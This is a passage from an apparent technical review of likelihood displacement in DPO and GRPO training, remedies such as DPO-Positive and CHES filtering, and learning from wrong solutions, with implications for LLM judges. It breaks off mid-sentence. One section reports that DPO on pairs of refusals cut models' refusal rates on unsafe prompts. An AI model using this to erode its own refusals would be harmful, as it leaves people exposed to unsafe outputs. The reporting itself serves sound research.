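Suppose one direction in this space runs from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and the three tokens' logits start at 0, 2 and 0. Training moves h along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is +1, so h moves towards agreement. If it moves by one unit, the logit of "Never" drops by 2, "No" drops by 1 and "Yes" rises by 1. The probability of "No" then falls from 0.79 to 0.49, while "Never" falls from 0.11 to 0.02 and "Yes" rises from 0.11 to 0.49. The log-likelihood margin between "No" and "Never" still grows from 2 to 3, which lowers the loss. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which pushes "No" up and "Never" down, so whether "No" becomes less likely depends on which effect is stronger.

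Razin and colleagues prove that a larger inner product between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors makes the preferred token's log-likelihood rise less or fall more. Other likely tokens add to this effect if their vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's.

For longer outputs the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. From this theory they derive a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

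$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Each h is the model's hidden embedding just before it writes one token of the output. Adding up these vectors gives one sum for each output. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred output's sum, and a higher score means a greater risk of displacement. If the preferred sum is (3, 1) and the rejected one is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected sum is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10.

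Length also affects the score. If the rejected sum is (6, 2), twice the preferred sum, the score is 20 − 10 = 10. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so longer rejected outputs tend to get higher scores. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a version of the score that divides by the outputs' lengths.

Tests on two public preference datasets compared CHES scores with displacement. Each model was trained with DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The ranking of the groups by CHES score matched their ranking by severity of displacement exactly. Preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups and much less likely in the highest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement,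 and neither did the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone. The risk therefore depends on how the model represents the two outputs, and counting their shared words does little to predict it.

The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely, covers only the immediate change, and sets a group of coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice. The five-group test is therefore better evidence for the score than the derivation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the fall in the good example's probability to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply.

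### Training a model to refuse and getting the opposite

Displacement can make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, and sampled two responses to each request. An evaluator labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

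DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. Breaking ties at random made little difference. Training on a pair of refusals is like training the model to prefer "No" over "Never". The model learns to prefer one way of declining over another, and in the process becomes more likely to comply.

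The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates drop again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter also selected the pairs that carry the most information about refusing. We therefore can't credit its success to embedding similarity alone. Still, training only on pairs of refusals also lowered refusal rates, which a lack of information would not explain.

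DPO has improved many chat models, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

### Four remedies and their costs

One common remedy adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred output, weighted by α, to the DPO loss. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.05 doubles the upward push on the preferred output at the start and supplies most of that push later, as DPO's own weight shrinks. The added term also trains the model to imitate the whole preferred text, including any flaws. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a term of this kind largely suppressed the decline, but does not test whether the decline would have occurred without it.

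DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the model only if the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_\theta(y^+)}\Big)\right]\right)$$

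with the prompt x left out for brevity. The last term is zero while the preferred output stays at least as likely as before. This makes the reference model's probability a floor for the preferred output, even where a better answer would need some of that probability.

A third method, *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the penalty on the rejected output by multiplying that output's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. The table shows each method's loss for the two outcomes from the start of this section, which have the same loss under DPO. The settings, chosen for illustration, are α = 0.05, λ = 5 and f = 0.75.

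| Loss | Before training (−10, −12) | Both fall (−14, −30) | Preferred output rises (−6, −22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| DPO with added NLL | 1.193 | 0.920 | 0.520 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 1.037 | 0.220 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.327 | 0.275 |

All three remedies favour the outcome in which the right judgment becomes more likely, but only DPO-Positive, with this λ, ranks the outcome in which both judgments become less likely below no training at all.

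Yang and colleagues calculate that, compared with a DPO step, one DPO-Shift step changes the preferred output's log-likelihood by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times the inner product of the two outputs' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the preferred output becomes more likely than it would after a DPO step. This was the case for 71.4% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For the remaining pairs, the preferred output becomes less likely than it would after a DPO step. A similar calculation shows that the margin is usually smaller than after a DPO step, and they recommend keeping f close to 1.

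The last remedy uses CHES scores to find and discard pairs that are too similar. This leaves the loss function unchanged, but it reduces the training data and takes time. Pang and colleagues report that scoring 60,000 pairs took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, while training on all of them took about 40.

Pang and colleagues also compared several remedies on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to general requests, with a correction for length. Plain DPO won 9.4% of comparisons. Adding the NLL term won 4.3%, and DPO-Positive won 4.5%. CHES filtering won 6.2% when it kept half of the pairs and 8.1% when it kept 90%. Their own method, which uses DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality and ordinary fine-tuning on the rest, won 14.4%. The researchers had an interest in their own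 method doing well, and one model and dataset provide limited evidence. But the added NLL term, which had prevented the loss of refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, did worse than plain DPO here. A developer would need to know whether displacement is doing harm before trying to prevent it.

Developers can also change the samples. Kim and colleagues argue that preference data should contain more high-quality answers, and that developers should draw new ones as the model improves. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the original preferred answers, then on better ones that a reward model had picked from the model's own samples, and then on a further round of improved answers. The final version won 58.6% of comparisons with the first, though each round's version won only 52% to 53% against the one before it. These win rates support using better samples in general, but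 don't show how much of the gain came from less displacement. Pipano and colleagues instead adjust DPO's β for each output, raising it as the output's probability falls to counter a further fall. They report less displacement and performance comparable to DPO's.

### When the fall does no harm

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, question whether developers should try to keep the preferred output's likelihood high. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses, at six settings each, and used a reward model to compare them with other chat models on 433 prompts. Neither the runs with the highest likelihood for preferred answers nor those with the widest margins performed best. A curve described the relation between likelihood and win probability about a quarter more accurately than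 a straight line. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower likelihood with more varied output and better performance on new prompts.

They also offer two warning signs that a fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens:

- If the entropy of these tokens (how evenly probability is spread among them) starts to fall while the preferred answers lose likelihood, other tokens are taking over from those in the preferred answers.
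- If the ten tokens' combined probability falls, the model's output is becoming more random.

They measured success by a reward model's score on general requests, which can miss a loss of correct reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO harmful to mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct. A model that becomes less likely to give one polite greeting has many others to use. But if it becomes less likely to write "72" after "3 × 24 =", the answers that become more likely are probably wrong.

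### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO samples fresh outputs from the model, which removes the off-policy examples that make the squeezing effect worst, but it still has a version of the problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, describe "lazy likelihood displacement", in which the likelihood of correct responses rises very little or falls.

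The researchers sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem and kept problems with both right and wrong ones. For each problem, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct solutions. Many changes were small, and in one of the three models a large share were negative. When they set negative advantages to zero, so that only correct solutions affected the update, most of the gains became much larger, but some became smaller. In one model, training without penalties lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, so the penalties were useful overall.

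The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong solutions were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. One such problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution listed all the primes correctly, then dropped 29 from its final list and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct first list as strongly as the mistake.

Their remedy scores each token k′ of a wrong solution by its effect on the correct ones:

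$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i} \sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'} \,\big\langle h^{+}_{i,k},\; h^{-}_{k'} \big\rangle$$

The sum runs over all tokens k of all correct solutions i. The h's are hidden embeddings, and α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. If a token's score exceeds a threshold, the method reduces or removes its penalty. The high-scoring tokens were often parts of correct steps, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example above, even though nobody had labeled the steps.

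Correct solutions gained more likelihood with this remedy, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points over plain GRPO. The accuracy gains are less convincing than the likelihood results, because the tests were small. The largest gain, for a model with 3 billion parameters, came mostly from five more correct answers on a 40-problem test, while scores on two of the other tests fell.

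Displacement may do much more damage when a model acts in several steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the documents that came back. Training with plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four models they tried. In the run they describe in most detail, the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat at first while rewards rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly while rewards kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. Then the likelihood fell steeply, the gradients exploded and the reward crashed.

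The wrong attempts increasingly began with a correct move. By step 140, about 60% of them opened with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt, and GRPO penalised those searches because the attempts later went wrong. The researchers describe a "death spiral" in which falling likelihood produces low-confidence outputs, which amplify the effect of the next penalties. Probability spread over more and more tokens, whereas the squeezing effect concentrates it.

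The researchers added a penalty that applies only to responses with average or better reward, only when the total likelihood of a step in the response falls, and only to the tokens responsible. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, while 0.01 delayed it by only about 20 training steps. With the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter base model got 48.0% of answers exactly correct across seven benchmarks, up from 35.0% with plain GRPO. The GRPO score comes from its best checkpoint before the collapse, which favors GRPO. The result fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, since a term that keeps likelihoods from falling might steady an unstable run whatever caused the instability.

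### What this implies for judges

No published work seems to have measured likelihood displacement in a trained judge. The evidence comes from chat models, math solvers and search agents, so applying it to judges is an inference.

The inference is somewhat plausible because the pairs that judges train on look prone to displacement. Both judgments discuss the same two answers, often in the same order and with the same phrases. *FairJudge* (2026), for example, pairs a stronger model's judgment with one by the current or a weaker judge on the same input. Developers of judges also routinely add an extra loss term as a remedy. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) adds a small NLL term to DPO to prevent over-optimisation, and *J4R* calls an added SFT loss common practice in judge training. This remedy may be one reason displacement has attracted little attention in judges.

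Edit distance predicted displacement badly, so shared wording alone doesn't determine whether it happens. In the pencil example, DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on the shared opening. One judgment then has "but" where the other has "and", and both continue with "its first step is". If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the pushes on these words nearly cancel too. The remaining push then falls mainly on "wrong" against "tidy" and on the verdict, where a developer would want it.

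Outcome labels can also produce a riskier pair, in which both judgments find the slip but one picks the wrong answer. DPO would penalise one correct diagnosis while rewarding another, much as it penalised one refusal while rewarding another in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Diagnoses in general might become less likely, and comments on layout more likely. The risk probably also grows when wrong judgments are longer than right ones, since long rejected outputs tended to have high CHES scores.

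In GRPO, the effect depends on how often a phrase appears in right and wrong judgments. In the earlier group, the six right judgments get +0.58 each and the two wrong ones get −1.73 each. If all eight begin with "Answer B sets out its steps clearly", the pushes on that opening add up to zero. If only two right judgments and both wrong ones begin that way, the total is 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −2.3. The opening then becomes less likely even in the two right judgments that use it, although it is true.

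A drop in the good example's likelihood doesn't prove damage, because the probability may have gone to equally good judgments. A judge can write "it multiplies incorrectly" instead of "its first step is wrong" and be just as useful. With only two possible verdicts, the total probability of the right verdict can rise even as a particular judgment that reaches it becomes less likely.

However, a judge can keep or even improve its accuracy while finding the slip less often. Suppose that before training it reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, 40% by finding the slip and 30% by preferring the shorter answer. After training, it might reach the right verdict in 85% of cases, 25% by finding the slip and 60% by preferring the shorter answer. To detect this change, an experimenter would track the likelihood of held-out right judgments during training, then sample new judgments and sort them by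 both verdict and diagnosis. Running the same training with and without an NLL term would show whether the usual remedy protects the diagnosis or only the wording of the judgments the judge is trained to imitate.

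## Does penalising wrong solutions make a model reason better?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models that solve problems, because a program can quickly check their final answers. In these experiments, training that also penalises wrong solutions usually produces more right answers than training on right solutions alone. It is harder to tell whether the reasoning steps improve too, because nearly all the experiments score only the final answer.

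### Adding wrong solutions to right ones

Early preference training did little for reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, got much larger gains from a simple recipe. They started with Llama-2-70B-chat, an open chat model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a solution counted as right if its final answer matched the known one, whatever its steps. They then paired right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem, and trained on the pairs with DPO plus an NLL term:

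$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

Here |y⁺| is the length of the right solution in tokens, α was 1 and β was 0.1. The trained model then generated new solutions to the same problems and the process repeated, with the latest model as the reference model.

They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

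| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on right solutions, one round | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with NLL, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with NLL, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

Current models score far higher, but comparing the methods is still useful because the three one-round methods learned from the same right solutions. Adding wrong solutions, with the combined loss, raised scores over SFT by 7.9 points on GSM8K and 5.0 on ARC-Challenge. On MATH, the hardest of the three benchmarks, the difference was only 0.9 points, and most of the first-round gain came from right solutions alone.

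On GSM8K, SFT on right solutions also raised the log-likelihood of wrong ones, almost to the same level, although the model never trained on them. The combined loss made right solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT performed worse because it raised the likelihood of both.

Without the NLL term, the right solutions on GSM8K became less likely during training, which is the likelihood displacement described in the previous section. Starting DPO from a model that had already trained on the right solutions did not help (60.3% accuracy). But displacement can't fully explain DPO's poor results, because on MATH the right solutions became slightly more likely under plain DPO and accuracy still did not improve.

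The NLL term had a large effect for its size. For a correct solution of 200 tokens, it adds only about a tenth to DPO's upward push on the solution's probability at the start of training, though its share grows as DPO's push shrinks.

Training on new mistakes also helped more than adding pairs in the same round. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round with new samples gave 78.0%. Later gains shrank, and the fourth round added only half a point.

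Some of the solutions counted as right must have contained bad reasoning, especially on ARC-Challenge, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The method still improved the model's answers, but Pang and colleagues did not grade the steps, so their results don't show how the model reached those answers.

### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

A wrong solution usually contains correct steps. Suppose a model answers the pencil problem with "3 × 24 = 72, and 72 + 15 = 88". The multiplication is correct, but a penalty on the whole solution makes both the multiplication and the faulty addition less likely. Training on the right solution in the pair cancels the effect on the multiplication only if that solution opens with the same words. In their work on search agents, Deng and colleagues proved that the penalty lowers the probability of correct actions most when the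 wrong attempt resembles a correct one, or when the model gave the wrong attempt a low probability.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tested how much models can learn from imitating wrong solutions. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned other models on either the right solutions or the wrong ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B on either kind raised its average mathematics score from 41.0 to 53.5. Its average score on tests of general reasoning rose from 44.5 to 51.4 after training on right solutions and to 66.2 after training on wrong ones.

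Part of that last difference may come from answer formats. An untrained Llama model scored 0.5% on one of the general tests, where guessing among up to ten options per question should have given it about 10%. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss, and it shows that penalising whole wrong solutions can suppress a good deal of useful reasoning. We can't conclude from it that a model would benefit from imitating its own mistakes, because the wrong solutions came from a different, newer model.

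Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tried to direct the penalty at the faulty step. They start from the chance of success after each step:

$$Q_i = P(\text{final answer is right} \mid x,\, \text{steps } 1 \ldots i), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

A_i is the advantage of step i, or how much that step changes the chance of success. The researchers estimate this without anyone labelling the steps, by letting a model finish the solution several times from each point and counting the right answers. In the pencil example, suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 80% of the time after "3 × 24 = 72" and 5% of the time after "72 + 15 = 88". The multiplication then has an advantage of +0.20 and the addition has an advantage of −0.75.

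Setlur and colleagues' method, per-step DPO, finds the step with the lowest chance of success, the "first pit". It cuts the wrong solution off there and pairs it with a complete right solution. This removes the penalty from everything after the pit, but not from the correct steps before it. They also analyse an ideal version in which both outputs share all their steps up to one decision, so the pushes on the shared steps cancel. They prove that this version has the same optimum as imitating the model's own steps with a weight of exp(A/β) on each. With β at 0.1, the correct multiplication would get a weight of 7.4 and the faulty addition about 0.0006, even though both come from the same wrong solution.

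The researchers tested per-step DPO on GSM8K and MATH with two 7-billion-parameter models, using training problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions improved results as much as doubling the number of problems, and per-step DPO improved them as much as multiplying it by eight. Standard DPO, which pairs whole solutions, did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The eightfold reduction is in problems, not computation, because estimating the chance of success at every step requires many extra completions.

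Setlur and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that training on wrong solutions can improve a model's individual reasoning steps. In one of their examples, a girl is saving for a 100-dollar wallet. The model correctly concludes that she needs 5 dollars more, but one of its steps states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars. An outcome label marks the whole solution as right, even though the estimated advantage of that step is low. The researchers inserted many such steps into correct solutions. A model that imitated those solutions did worse than before and often wrote more such steps. Per-step training then raised its accuracy by more than 6%.

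Penalising individual steps only works if a bad step lowers the chance of success. A model that has memorised its training problems reaches the right answer even after a useless step, so the step looks harmless. In a small path-finding task, per-step DPO greatly improved models that had trained briefly or for the right length of time, but did not help one that had trained for too long.

Judges would have a similar problem for a different reason. Setlur and colleagues had the model complete each solution five times and, in effect, counted a success if any completion was right. A judge that writes something useless and then picks one of two verdicts at random is right half the time, but at least one of five such verdicts is right 97% of the time, so nearly every step would look good. Giving a judge per-step credit would require measuring how often single completions succeed, with enough completions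 to tell a 50% success rate from, say, 60%.

### Training on wrong solutions alone

If penalties teach something themselves, they should help even when no right solution gets a reward. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They note that reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one minimises

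$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y \text{ right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

They trained some models only to make right solutions more likely and others only to make wrong ones less likely. Each model generated its own solutions during training, eight for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH.

Their main measure, Pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They sampled n solutions per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

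$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two of eight solutions are correct, Pass@1 is 0.25 and Pass@4 is 0.79. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on AIME 2025, a harder competition, with 256 solutions per problem.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
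| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |

A model trained only with penalties for wrong solutions nearly matched one trained with GRPO on the first attempt at MATH problems. It also kept the benefit of making many attempts, which the model trained on right solutions lost.

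The size of this difference is surprising because the two halves of the loss are the same objective. Every solution is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of wrong solutions raises that of right ones by the same amount. With unlimited samples, both kinds of training would make identical updates. The difference must therefore come from practical details, such as having only eight samples per problem, making several updates per batch, and averaging the loss over tokens.

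The small number of samples probably matters a lot. Suppose a problem has two good solutions and the model happens to sample only one. Rewarding that solution makes the model less likely to sample the other next time, so a chance imbalance between them can grow. Penalising a wrong solution instead tends to leave the model able to sample both good ones.

Zhu and colleagues give a similar account based on single tokens. When a token is penalised, the probability it loses goes to other tokens that were already plausible under the model. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, such as those fixed by ordinary grammar, hardly change in probability, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

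The same penalty produces the squeezing effect, but here it kept the model's outputs varied. One reason is that the model rarely samples the unlikely tokens that cause the squeeze. Averaged over many samples, the push on a token with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Mistakes that a model samples itself are also more plausible. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) claims that models learn better from plausible reasoning.

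### Existing ability or new ability

Penalties seem mostly to bring out ability the model already has. On MATH, training on penalties alone made the model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts was 96.9% both before and after training.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this reading more directly. In its "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while rewarding right solutions alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, and penalties were enough to make it available with thinking mode off.

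A new ability would show up as problems that the trained model solves and the original model cannot, however many attempts it gets. The rise in AIME scores at 256 attempts, from 46.7% to 53.3%, suggests this, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers below 1,000, so a model could guess one correctly in 256 attempts. The results don't rule out new abilities either, because the original model was already close to the maximum score on MATH and the training runs were short.

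There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that penalties alone can add much, because they barely raise the probability of a step that is very unlikely at the start. A long training run could still make such a step likely through a series of small changes, since each one alters what the model samples next.

Pass@k can't answer the same question for judges, because a judge that picks between two answers at random will name the better one at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. An experimenter would have to run the judge many times before and after training and count how often it finds the actual error.

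### How far the result generalises

Other models have not done as well on penalties alone. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three models, using DAPO, a relative of GRPO, to combine rewards and penalties. On the same Qwen2.5 mathematics model, rewards and penalties each helped on their own, but combining them worked better. On a version of Qwen that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, using either alone made the model worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, penalties alone led to no steady progress and eventually to garbled characters, while rewards alone taught the model to guess answers without working through the steps.

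Tang and colleagues also counted the word sequences in the model's solutions that had not appeared earlier in training. Penalties produced the most new sequences, and the researchers take this as a sign that penalties help a model discover new reasoning. This is weak evidence, because garbled text would also score well.

Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after several hundred steps of training on penalties alone. Rewarding right solutions at a tenth of the usual weight avoided the decline and gave the best results on most of their measures.

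Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derived another way to prevent drift. They ask what a model should become if all we know is which outputs are bad, and answer that it should be the reference model with the bad outputs removed. This leads to an objective to maximise:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \text{ bad}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

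The KL term measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. They found it necessary for learning from bad outputs alone, but not for learning from good ones. In the earlier example with "tidy" at 0.30, removing "tidy" and keeping the rest in proportion gives 0.71 for "clear" and 0.29 for "wrong", whereas a single step of the bare log penalty gave almost all of the lost probability to "clear". The KL term protects less likely alternatives such as "wrong", but it contains no information that "wrong" is the better word.

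Penalties may be especially useful where a checker can reject bad answers but not confirm good ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that rewarding everything that passes such a checker pushes the model towards errors the checker misses. If the aim is good reasoning, outcome labels on judgments are one-sided in much the same way, because a wrong verdict shows that something went wrong but a right one may be luck.

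### Following the penalty through a whole training run

The accounts so far describe penalties in isolation or over a single update, but in DPO and GRPO, penalties act together with rewards for thousands of updates. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) introduces endpoint probing, a way to separate penalties from rewards.

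They first train a model to the end and collect its answers to prompts it did not train on. These answers are the endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from during training, and calculate whether each part of the loss was pushing the model towards those answers:

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

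L_end is the negative log-likelihood of the endpoints, L is the part of the training loss in question, and θ_t is the model at checkpoint t. If the score δ is positive, a small training step on L makes the final answers more likely. Gradients add, so the reward and penalty scores sum to the score for the whole loss. For example, if the endpoint gradient is (2, 1), a reward gradient of (3, 0) scores 6 and a penalty gradient of (−1, −2) scores −4, so the whole loss scores 2. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the actual effects of single training steps and found a nearly perfect correlation.

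The results depended on the training method. NPO is a penalty-only method for making a model forget specific information. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that estimates a separate advantage for each token.

| Training | Rewards push | Penalties push |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | (none) | Towards the final answers |
| DPO, familiar kinds of prompt | Towards them | In no clear direction |
| DPO, new kinds of prompt | Towards them early, away later | Away early, towards them later |
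| PPO and GRPO | Towards them throughout | Away throughout |

In DPO, the penalties therefore helped shape the model's answers only on new kinds of prompt, and only late in training. Early on they acted more like a regulariser, which stops training from going too far in one direction. To test whether this restraint was useful, Wang and colleagues removed the penalties early in training and, in a separate run, the rewards late in training. Both changes lowered the model's win rate against its starting version. The early test is more convincing, because the late one left only penalties, and training on penalties alone can harm a model for other reasons.

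In PPO and GRPO, rewards and penalties had opposite effects that largely cancelled out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives. A version of DPO that drew fresh samples before each update behaved like ordinary DPO, so training on the model's own samples does not by itself explain the pattern.

Wang and colleagues disagree with the earlier accounts. Zhu and colleagues argued that their analysis of penalties carries over to PPO and GRPO, where penalties would still steer the model towards plausible alternatives. Ren and Sutherland used the effect of a single update to explain what happens in DPO. Wang and colleagues accept the single-update mathematics and the result for penalties alone, which is consistent with their NPO experiment, but they deny that the effect adds up to a stable target once rewards are also used. Both sides agree that penalties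 help to preserve variety.

Another possible explanation for the negative scores in GRPO does not involve exploration. A model's final answers have much in common with its earlier wrong ones, including their style and many correct steps. Penalising a whole wrong solution makes these shared features less likely, and so makes the final answers less likely too. This would be the same problem that Setlur and colleagues tried to solve, seen in a different measurement.

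Wang and colleagues also used their findings to adjust the strength of the penalties during training, and report better results than the standard methods on every task they tried. The gains were sizeable for DPO. On one model, the win rate was 72% with the standard method and between 84% and 88% with several alternative schedules. The evidence for GRPO is much weaker. On one task, the chosen schedule reduced the penalties by at most 0.1%, which is unlikely to have caused a real improvement.

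Wang and colleagues included the final model's answers whether or not they were right, so sorting those answers by correctness would help decide between the two explanations. If penalties in GRPO push the model away from right final answers as strongly as from wrong ones, they are probably suppressing shared material. If they push it mainly away from wrong ones, they are doing what a developer would want. The same test would work on a judge if its final judgments were sorted by whether they identify the actual error.

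## Does it matter what is wrong with the wrong example?

Most of the experiments in the last section used whatever wrong solutions a model happened to produce. Such solutions differ from right ones in more than their mistakes. They may be longer, break the required format, or come from harder problems or a different model. The model being trained may learn to detect one of these differences instead of the mistake.

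### A telltale opening

Suppose that every wrong judgment in the training data, including the one about the pencils, opens with "Let me compare the answers", and that no right judgment does. This could happen if the developer used a different prompt to collect the wrong judgments. Con-J's hints about which answer to favour carry a milder form of this risk. Suppose also that the judge being trained starts half of its own judgments this way, whether they are right or wrong.

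DPO can now succeed without changing what the judge writes after the opening. Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of the telltale opening by 30. The probability of other openings rises from 0.5 to almost 1, which adds 0.7 to the log-likelihood of each right judgment. With β = 0.1, the bracket in the DPO loss reaches 3.07 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.045. The judge would also rank new pairs almost perfectly if the developer made them the same way. But after "its first step is", it would still write "tidy" exactly as often as before.

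The shortcut also slows learning about the slip itself. The model will probably learn the opening first, because the opening is the same in every pair and the slip is different each time. As the gap widens, DPO's weight on the pair falls to 9% of its starting value, and the training signal on "wrong" and "tidy" falls by the same proportion.

GRPO avoids part of this problem because it draws every output in a group from the same model and prompt. Right and wrong outputs can still differ in length and format, for example when a judge reaches the length limit before giving a verdict.

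### Wrong solutions that look right

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* starts from the claim that models quickly learn to avoid obvious errors and gain little from seeing more of them. The researchers did not test this claim directly, but DPO's shrinking weight makes it reasonable. They trained a model to write wrong solutions that look right, using GRPO with the usual reward turned round:

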